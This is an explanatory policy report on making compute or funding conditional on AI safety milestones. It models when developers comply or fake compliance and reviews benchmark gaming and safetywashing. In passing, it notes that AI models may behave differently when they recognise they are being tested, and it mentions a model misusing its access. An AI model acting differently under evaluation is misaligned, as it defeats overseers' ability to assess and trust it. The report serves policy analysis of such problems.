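# Tying Compute or Funding to Safety Milestones: Does It Change What AI Developers Do?

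## What it means to tie compute or money to a safety milestone

Developers of the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of computing power and the money to pay for it, and many get both from someone else. The supplier can make the chips or cash conditional on the developer first taking a safety measure, or continuing to follow one. Lenders such as the International Monetary Fund have set conditions on loans to governments for decades, a practice called conditionality. For AI developers the idea is new, and so far it exists mostly as proposals, a few terms in deals, and promises that companies have made to themselves.

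In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) rents 100,000 AI chips from a cloud company and wants 100,000 more. The cloud company agrees to supply them once an outside evaluator confirms that the developer has protected its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft by a criminal gang. If the evaluator finds the protection inadequate, the cloud company rents the new chips to another customer for six months, after which the developer can try again.

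A condition is a rule under which a provider gives, continues or increases a resource only if the recipient does a stated thing. The provider is whoever controls the resource and sets the terms. In the example, the provider is the cloud company and the recipient is the developer. The resource is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, but it could also be money. The safety milestone is the stated, checkable thing that the developer must do or show, which here is protecting the weights. The check is the evaluator's examination. The consequence is what follows from the result, which here is whether the developer gets chips now or in six months at the earliest.

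Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something close to this, with a government as the provider. Companies would get the newest chips in bulk only if they accepted oversight. That oversight might grow to include a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, before each large run. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run. Belfield would apply the same rule to countries, so that one without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips at all.

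A condition can be announced without a clear threshold or anyone to judge whether it has been met. In May 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to rent data-centre capacity to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Musk's own AI business. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) both left open whether the contract included it. Musk's post made the provider, recipient and consequence clear, but it set no threshold for harm and named nobody to judge it. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk later described a base term of 180 days, with the notice period only after that, according to The Next Web's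 *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Under either version, SpaceX could soon leave without proving harm, so a harm clause may add little.

### The forms a condition can take

Providers can arrange these parts in several ways, which differ mostly in what the developer has already received and who loses money when the milestone is delayed.

When payment comes after a result, the developer funds the safety work itself and the provider pays once a check confirms the result, as with a prize. The provider pays nothing if the work fails, but a developer short of cash may be unable to start.

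The provider can reduce that problem by splitting the resource into instalments, or tranches, each with its own condition. The developer then has something to work with, and the provider never risks more than one unearned tranche. The second block of chips in the example above is a tranche. This arrangement is weakest near the end, when a provider that has released four of five tranches may want the project finished almost as much as the developer does.

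A provider can also withhold part of the money or compute it already supplies. For example, a developer that gets a fixed sum or a fixed number of chip-hours each month might lose a tenth of it until it repairs a stated fault. Because the developer has planned around the full amount, a cut can hurt more than missing out on a bonus of the same size.

A growth cap lets the recipient keep what it has but forbids it to grow until it has fixed stated faults. This has almost no effect on a firm of steady size, but frontier developers are growing fast. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Newer chips also do more per watt, so Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose roughly seventeenfold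 over those two years. If a cap had frozen OpenAI at its late-2023 size, the company would have ended 2025 with about 6% of the compute it actually had.

A standing share of compute for safety differs from the other arrangements because the developer passes or fails in each period, and passing never ends the obligation. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), suggests that the US government require developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers. Developers would also have to spend a share on safety research that they publish, starting at around 5% and rising to at least 25%. Auditors inside the companies would check the split.

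Some conditions would take effect only when a danger appears. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes an "if-then" rule for AI systems that automate AI research. If that activity crosses a risk threshold, developers would get incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers or towards safety work. This threshold measures danger, so crossing it starts the obligation instead of ending it.

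### Conditions before release and promises afterwards

In any of these forms, a provider can require the recipient to meet the condition before receiving the resource, or provide the resource in return for a promise to meet it. As an example of the first approach, Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could make companies prevent the theft of model weights before they train more powerful models. Musk's claimed right to take chips back is an example of the second.

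If the milestone is checked before the compute or money is released, the developer carries the risk, because it does the work before receiving anything. If the milestone is checked afterwards, the provider carries the risk. When the developer falls short, the provider has to take back something the company is already using, which invites argument, delay and lawsuits. Compute is somewhat easier to take back than money, since the owner of rented chips can disconnect them, whereas a developer that has spent a grant cannot easily return it. But disconnecting the chips does not undo training that has already happened. The developer keeps the finished model and can copy it and run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train. A threat to reclaim compute therefore gives the provider much less influence over a model that has already been trained than over the next training run.

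A safeguard checked before release can lapse the week after the evaluator leaves. Providing compute or money in instalments partly solves this, because a promise attached to one tranche can become a precondition of the next. After the last tranche, there is nothing left to withhold if the developer breaks a promise.

### Who controls what a frontier developer needs

| What the developer needs | Who controls it | What withholding looks like |
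|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A few designers and manufacturers; governments, through export rules | A refused sale or licence |
| Cloud capacity | Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | The next block stays off, or the lease ends |
| Capital | Shareholders and lenders | No new round, or no further draw on a loan |
| Sites and power | Planning authorities, utilities, national governments | No building permit or grid connection |
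| Large contracts | Government departments and big corporate customers | The customer buys elsewhere |
| Internal allocation | The developer's management and board | Chips move from one team to another |

How hard any of these people can push depends partly on what the developer could get elsewhere and whether the provider is a separate company. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own vast amounts of hardware. A condition on cloud capacity therefore comes from an outside company for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and Meta would be imposing it on themselves.

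A single deal can also involve both capital and compute. Epoch AI's account of one Anthropic financing describes AI XPV Platform, a company set up to borrow from investors, buy racks of Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the racks are the collateral. A missed payment is what puts the racks at risk. A lender could in principle add a missed safeguard as a second trigger and enforce it in much the same way.

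Internal allocation differs from the other levers because only management decides what the chips are used for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute into shares for research on more capable models (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that *x* + *s* + *i* = 1. Any increase in the safety share must therefore come from capabilities research or customers. Gan's reference case uses assumed, not measured, shares of 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A cloud company that withholds a tenth of a developer's chips reduces the total but doesn't control how the rest is divided, and the developer could respond by cutting safety research.

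### Why compute attracts so much attention

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute as a lever, based on four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same chip-hour. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply chain is narrow. When the paper was written, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML made the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

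The other inputs to AI are weaker on these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset for almost nothing, and there is no good unit for measuring talent. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on more than one.

Ownership of AI compute has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the chips have become more varied. Google was the largest single owner, mainly because of chips it designed itself, so a condition applied only to Nvidia's sales would miss much of the compute Google DeepMind uses.

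Compute controls face real objections. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and that some powerful specialised models were never large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. They also note that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and call suspicion about this healthy. *Beyond Training* (2026), on governing AI systems once they are in use, cites an argument by Alexander that efficient models with freely downloadable weights make compute controls partly obsolete, because people can run them without relying on a handful of cloud companies.

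That last point is strong against attempts to control who *uses* AI, but weaker against conditions on frontier developers. They want to be ahead of everyone else, and as long as more compute still produces a better model, they need more of it than everyone else. The more serious limit here is that counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A provider can establish that a developer has a million chips far more easily than it can establish that a quarter of them are used for safety work.

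### Grants for safety research are something else

Governments and companies also fund safety research directly, which is different from tying money to a safety milestone. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research that tries to make AI systems reliably act as their makers intend. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund totalled over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project also offered cloud credits and expert advice, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The department promised a second round for the summer, but the institute now says on its page that a similar programme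 in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The fund pays for researchers' work, and its donors include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. No frontier developer would lose compute or money by carrying on as before. The research may well be useful, and a developer may adopt the results, but it would do so because it found them persuasive or convenient. That would not be evidence that attaching conditions to compute or money changes what developers do.

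### What would show that a condition worked

A condition works if it makes the developer behave differently than it would have otherwise, and if the difference lasts. Providers are most likely to publish compliance rates, but these do not establish either of those things.

Suppose a cloud company offers the chip deal to ten developers and eight pass the check, but six of those eight had already budgeted for the same protections. Compliance is 80%, but the condition changed what only two of the ten companies did, so its effect is 20 percentage points. If one of those two drops the protections once the chips are running, the lasting effect is 10 points. The other six companies' compliance is a selection effect. They would have acted anyway, so counting them makes the condition look more effective than it is.

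A compliance rate can also understate a scheme's effect. Suppose a second provider sets a much harder milestone, and only three developers in ten meet it. If none of them would have met it without the incentive, the effect is 30 percentage points, which is larger than the first provider's despite the lower compliance rate.

Providers can produce selection without meaning to. A milestone negotiated with the industry tends to be close to what the industry already does, and developers that dislike the terms don't sign, so they are never counted as failures. Providers may also pick recipients they already approve of. In the posts that Willison collected, Musk said he became comfortable with the lease after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by them, and that SpaceX would supply companies "taking the right steps". If Anthropic never triggers the clause, that won't show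 that the clause influenced its behavior.

With hundreds of recipients, a researcher could estimate what they would have done without the condition by assigning it at random, or by comparing recipients just above and just below a cut-off. There are too few frontier developers for either method; Epoch's survey of the largest users of AI compute covers five. Researchers must instead rely on circumstantial evidence: whether the developer's plans already included the safeguard before the condition existed, whether competitors under no condition adopted it at about the same time, and whether it was still in place a year after the last tranche.

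## When a developer complies, pretends or walks away

A developer that wants another 100,000 chips can protect its model weights, fake compliance well enough to convince the evaluator, or rent chips from a supplier with looser safety conditions. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a similar choice, in which people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. The same reasoning gives a rule for when a condition will produce real safety work, illustrated here with invented numbers.

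### The price of pretending

Let *V* be the tranche's value to the developer. Real compliance costs *c*, including any delay to the developer's products but excluding what it would have spent on the safeguard anyway. Paper compliance, which meets the condition's wording or measure without making the intended change, costs *k*. The evaluator detects paper compliance with probability *d*. If it does, the provider responds with probability *w* by withholding the tranche and imposing a penalty *F*, such as a forfeited deposit.

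An honest developer ends up with *V* − *c*. A developer that pretends always pays *k*, and with probability *d* × *w* it also loses the tranche and pays the penalty. On average it ends up with *V* − *k* − *dw*(*V* + *F*). Honesty pays at least as well when

*d* × *w* ≥ (*c* − *k*) / (*V* + *F*)

The left side is the chance that pretending leads to a loss. The right side is what the developer saves by pretending, divided by what it stands to lose.

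Suppose the tranche is worth 100, real compliance costs 60 and paper compliance costs 10. Pretending saves 50. With no penalty, *d* × *w* must reach 50/100, or 0.5, to cancel that saving. With a penalty of 100, it must reach only 50/200, or 0.25.

| Penalty *F* | Chance that the provider withholds (*w*) | Detection rate needed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 71% |
| 0 | 0.4 | No rate is enough |
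| 100 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.2 | No rate is enough |

If there is no penalty and the provider follows through only 40% of the time, honesty is not the developer's best option, even when the evaluator catches every fake. Spending money on better evaluators is then a waste, and the provider needs to follow through more often or add a penalty. Low values of *w* are common when the provider wants the project to go ahead. The economist Jakob Svensson made a similar argument about aid donors who pay whether or not the recipient has reformed.

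At the other extreme, a developer that had already budgeted for the safeguard has a *c* near zero. It complies whatever the evaluator and provider do, so its compliance is an example of the selection effect.

The developer must also prefer the deal to its outside option. Honest compliance leaves it with 40, so it won't comply honestly if a rival cloud company offers chips worth a net 50 with no conditions. It may still sign, however. If *d* × *w* is only 0.3 and there is no penalty, pretending brings in 60 on average, more than either honesty or the rival's offer. If the provider doubles *d* × *w* to 0.6, pretending brings in 30 and the developer leaves. The provider then records a higher rate of real compliance among its remaining customers, although no developer has become safer.

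A large penalty also falls on honest developers when the evaluator makes mistakes, so it is a worse substitute for good detection than it looks. Suppose the evaluator wrongly fails one honest developer in ten and the provider always withholds support after a fail. The honest developer's average gain drops from 40 to 30 with no penalty, and to 20 with a penalty of 100. An outside offer worth 25 would then draw the developer away only if there were a penalty.

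The threat of losing later tranches can deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose there are three tranches with the same numbers, and the provider permanently cuts off a developer it catches cheating. A developer caught on the first tranche also loses the 40 it would have earned honestly on each of the remaining two, so *F* is 80 and *d* × *w* must reach only 0.28. The threshold rises to 0.36 on the second tranche and 0.5 on the last. The temptation to pretend therefore grows as the project nears its end, even if the provider's resolve never weakens.

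### Work that the milestone doesn't measure

A developer can meet a milestone honestly and still become less safe overall. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, in a model of workers who divide their effort among several tasks. If an employer pays only for the tasks it can measure, workers shift effort to those tasks from the rest. Paying teachers for test scores, for example, encourages them to teach to the test and neglect students' curiosity or clear speech.

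A developer might have 20 safety researchers, ten protecting its model's weights and ten looking for signs that the model behaves differently when it knows it is being evaluated. If a provider offers chips in exchange for better protection of the weights, the developer could move six people from the second group to the first, pass the check and get the chips. It would not have faked anything, so detecting more faked compliance would change nothing, but only four people would be left on a problem that may matter more.

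The result holds only if the tasks compete for the same resources. If the developer can hire six new security engineers, the other team may lose nobody. Some tasks also help each other. For example, logs that record who accessed the weights may help researchers spot a model that is misusing its access. But experienced safety researchers are hard to replace quickly, and compute spent on one project is unavailable to another.

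Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about unmeasured work should sometimes weaken the reward for measured work, or pay a flat wage. For a provider, this conflicts with the decision rule, under which a larger *V* or *F* always helps. A bigger reward discourages cheating on the milestone but also encourages the developer to neglect everything else. Proposals to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety partly avoid this problem because they cover all safety work, though they reward spending rather than results.

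### What the chips themselves do

Chips also differ from an ordinary prize in that the winner can use them to build a more dangerous system. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. If *P* is the compute a developer spends on performance and *S* the compute it spends on safety, then

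performance = *B* × *P*ᵝ

safety odds = *A* × *S*ᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ

Safety odds of 9 mean that the developer is nine times as likely to avoid causing a disaster as to cause one, a 90% chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with extra compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety odds. Jensen and colleagues chose these power laws because the performance of neural networks tends to follow them, but they acknowledge that much less research exists on how safety scales.

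The developers then compete. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome is the product of each developer's chance of being safe. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, making compute more expensive for all of them raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. At a higher price, developers buy less compute for both performance and safety. Their systems are weaker and so easier to make safe, but less safety work goes into them. The product θβ measures the strength of the first effect and α the strength of the second, so safety improves when θβ is larger than α.

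Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute doubles performance. A developer with safety odds of 9 quadruples its compute for both performance and safety. If θ is 0.5, its odds rise to about 12.7, a 93% chance of safety. If θ is 2, they fall to 4.5, or 82%. To keep the odds at 9 when θ is 2, the developer would have to multiply its safety compute by 16 while quadrupling its performance compute.

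This calculation shows returns to scale, or what happens if a developer multiplies everything by four. It doesn't show the equilibrium, in which each developer chooses a new split in response to prices and its rivals. Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria by letting simulated developers adjust to one another until none could gain by changing. They tested their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them, and they did not estimate θ for real AI systems.

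Even so, a provider has reason to be careful about the size of a reward. If θ is 2 and the developer keeps the same split, a tranche that quadruples its compute halves its safety odds. The safeguard that earned the tranche would have to double those odds to offset the loss.

If only one developer gets cheaper compute and θ is not too low, a modest discount at first makes disaster more likely, for much the same reason that cheaper compute for everyone can: as the developer buys more, its performance outpaces its safety. As its price falls towards zero, however, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete in practice and it can turn its attention and its nearly free compute to safety. This result assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that valued a more capable system for its own sake would keep improving performance after its rivals had dropped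 out. Such a large discount also amounts to creating a near-monopoly, and the model leaves out the other harms of doing so.

Giving the most cautious developer a discount on compute does not always produce the most safety. Jensen and colleagues simulated two developers, one of which believed a disaster would be twice as bad as the other did. In one set of simulations, half-price compute for the less cautious developer produced more safety than the same discount for the cautious one, at every value of θ they plotted. When the cautious developer gets the discount, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the lost safety. When the less cautious developer gets it, that developer is under less pressure to cut corners, and the cautious one still cuts few. With other parameter values, the cautious developer was the better recipient if θ was high.

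Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the cautious developer as the one who believes that safety takes more work. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping that developer is better when the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, but the discount can backfire when they are close. None of these discounts come with conditions, because the paper leaves contracts that trade cheap compute for a safety commitment to future work. Its results therefore describe the side effects of handing over compute, which a condition would have to outweigh.

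### Rewards, sanctions and fines

A provider may also be a competitor, as SpaceX is to Anthropic. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a race in which competitors reward and punish one another. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The winner's prize is far larger than the income from any single round. A team that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has been doing better.

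If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, caution spreads without help when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, the teams are better off on average when everyone skips precautions. Between 33% and 78%, all of them would gain if everyone took precautions, but teams that skip them win and others imitate them. The 33% threshold assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, which fits frontier AI poorly. If the public were harmed too, skipping precautions would be worth it for society in fewer cases.

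Han and colleagues then let careful teams slow down careless ones (a sanction) or speed up other careful ones (a reward), in both cases by giving up some of their own speed. In the middle range of risk, sanctions usually reduced careless behaviour at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more. But strong sanctions, unlike rewards, also suppressed fast development in the low-risk range, where it is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when there is good early evidence that it is high.

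Another of their checks, relevant to the penalty *F*, sometimes took a whole round's payoff from careless teams after detection, and the findings hardly changed. In their main simulations the prize was worth 10,000 and a round's income 4, so losing one round's income mattered little compared with a better chance of winning. Slowing the careless team down worked because it reduced that chance. By the same logic, withholding compute may deter a frontier developer more than a fine of equal accounting value.

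*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares fines with subsidies in a more ordinary market, where one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays the cost. The developer and the firms can all invest in extra safety training, and the developer has a reason to do so because it can charge more for a safer model. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

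In this market, higher fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, but someone has to pay for them. Tsoy also considers a minimum safety standard. A strict standard may lead firms to give up the model or drive the developer out of the market, which is the equivalent of walking away in this setting.

Under these equations, a developer can also meet a milestone in full without making the final product any safer. As long as the client firms invest at all, they top up the developer's safety training to a fixed total. If that total is 100 units and the developer supplies 40, each firm adds 60. If a new condition raises the developer's contribution to 70, each firm cuts its own to 30. The total stays at 100 until the developer's contribution alone exceeds 100.

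A weak minimum standard may even make a product less safe than no standard would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds this effect in a model of a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's product. Tsoy does not find it and attributes the difference to that model's simpler costs and lack of competition and bargaining. Because two plausible models of the same supply chain differ on whether a weak rule helps or hurts, neither is a safe basis for setting a low milestone and hoping to raise it later.

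### Who gives up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capabilities R&D, and Gan asks which a regulator should choose. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field within 18 months. The chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75%. The regulator may reduce the AI services customers receive over that period by up to 11.5%, and may delay each advance in capability by at most a year.

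Taking compute for safety work from capabilities R&D slows progress, while taking it from customers does not. Slower progress gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous level of capability for longer and makes customers wait longer for the finished system. Which source is better depends largely on what happens to the research compute once the system is finished. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all compute, they would lose a lot from delay, and the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they could use less, capabilities R&D should contribute too.

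If the extra compute comes from customer services, raising safety's share from 5% to a constant 15% or so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using that compute early reduces the risk further for the same loss of services. In the best such schedule Gan found, safety starts with over a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the midpoint of capability progress, which lowers the risk to 51%. Early safety knowledge protects every later stage, and customers lose less because the total stock of compute is still small. When the starting risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Allowing cuts to capabilities R&D as well lowers the 51% figure by less than one percentage point.

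That does not settle where the extra safety compute should come from in practice. The answer changes if capabilities R&D already takes more than 64% of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes from those figures that the extra safety compute should come from capabilities R&D. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

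The percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure based on another judgment by the AI Futures Project. The model has a single lab with no aims of its own and a regulator that can see how the lab uses its compute and enforce the shares. In terms of the decision rule, detection and enforcement are perfect and the developer never chooses whether to comply. The results therefore show how much compliance might help, but not whether a condition would make a developer comply.

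*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing under the same 75% scenario, with each required to devote 25% of its compute to safety. Risk falls only to 53.6%. Safety work makes speed less dangerous, so each lab has less reason to hold back and raises its research share from 50% to 75%. If the pace of research were also coordinated, risk would be 4.1%.

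The size of that response is doubtful. A lab that puts 75% of its compute into research and 25% into safety has none left to serve customers. The model allows this because its labs do not aim to earn revenue from customers, but real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips. In a less extreme calculation in the same paper, safety research becomes 25% more productive. Risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

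The race also helps explain why *c* can be so much larger than the cost of the safety work itself. In Gan's calibration, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by 2.5, a figure chosen to make the simulated labs race at the assumed speed, not taken from market data. At the same rate, if a lab spends three months on a safeguard while two equal rivals carry on, its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 29%. If the prize is worth ten tranches, the delay alone costs 48 in the units of the first example, out of a total *c* of 60.

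Applying the condition to all three labs prevents the honest ones from falling behind, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. If two labs actually spend three months on the safeguard, the third can raise its chance of winning to about 39% by pretending to do the same. That gain is worth 52, slightly more than the loss it would avoid by cheating while its rivals carried on.

### Faked safety

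All of these models leave out most of what makes conditions hard to enforce. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers get exactly the safety they pay for. In the race Han and colleagues studied, teams can see whether their rivals took precautions. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Gan assumes that a regulator can tell safety compute from other compute. None of them includes a developer that passes a check by claiming safety work it never did, or a provider that discovers this and pays anyway.

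The formulas of Jensen and colleagues can illustrate how much this matters, with α and β set to 0.5 and θ to 1. Suppose two identical developers have 100 units of compute each and promise to spend half on safety. If both do so, each has safety odds of 9 to 1, and the chance that neither causes a disaster is 81%. Now suppose one of them labels 30 units of performance work as safety research, so it really spends 20 units on safety and 80 on performance. Its safety odds halve to 4.5 to 1, its chance of winning the race rises from 50% to 56%, and the chance that neither developer causes a disaster drops to 74%. Its accounts still show an even split, so a provider that relied on them would release the next tranche.

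## What can serve as a safety milestone, and how it can be met on paper

As a safety milestone, a provider could ask for a score on an evaluation, a published safety framework, a safety case that a reviewer has accepted, or an outside audit of the developer's practices. Some of these are much easier to fake than others. The choice affects the cost of real compliance (*c*), the cost of paper compliance (*k*) and the chance that anyone notices the difference.

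### A score on an evaluation

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A provider of compute or funding might require that a model refuse 95% of dangerous requests, or that it score below some level on a test of hacking skill. The developer often runs the test itself, although an outside evaluator can do it. Running a test costs much less than training a model. To meet the milestone honestly, the developer must also do the work of making the model safer until it passes, but it can meet the milestone on paper with only the work needed to raise the score.

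Developers already work hard to raise scores that bring them only publicity. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10.

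This practice raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest of many ratings is probably a lucky one. If the ratings vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 10 will be about 31 points above that average, and the best of 27 about 40 points above.

The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is in dispute. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent simulated estimates. Their summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. If scores are normally distributed, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. They also ran a more useful test on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other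 models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the tested models and competes on the leaderboard.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test privately, and that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Willison complained that LMArena's initial reply on social media had skipped the most interesting point, that companies could publish their best score and hide the others.

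LMArena is right that the identical copies' scores differed only by chance, but a company can still benefit from chance by choosing the copy that scored higher. New votes remove that benefit. A provider that releases chips as soon as a model passes has no equivalent of those votes, so it should first retest the chosen version on new questions.

A developer can also train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI system, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but many safety evaluations are also fixed sets of questions, so safety milestones may be open to the same kind of training.

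### When the score measures something else

A developer may not need to do anything special to raise a safety score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability rankings matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer.

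| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
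| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

The problem is worse when the reward is compute. TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1% correlation with training compute. If a provider released each batch of chips in return for a higher TruthfulQA score, the developer could use one batch to train a larger model, whose higher score would probably secure the next. The larger model might well repeat fewer misconceptions, which is a real improvement, but the developer would have made it anyway.

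A provider can avoid some of this by choosing the measure carefully. For example, several measures score how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models, while a measure that isolates the mismatch had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

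A measure can also fail when no one is gaming it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, was a standard measure of AI coding ability until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended dropping it. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found contamination, which means that models had seen some of the tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too.

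Faulty tests make a model look less able than it is, so they could let a dangerous model through a test of dangerous abilities, where the provider wants a low score. Contamination makes a model look more able, so it is the greater worry when the provider wants a high score on a safety test. Both problems can occur without anyone cheating. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a flawless evaluation may not predict their behaviour in ordinary use.

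### A published safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will find and control serious risks from its models. The provider can check in an afternoon that the framework exists and covers the right topics. Complying on paper takes a few people's time, but following the framework can cost far more, especially if it requires the company to hold back a profitable model.

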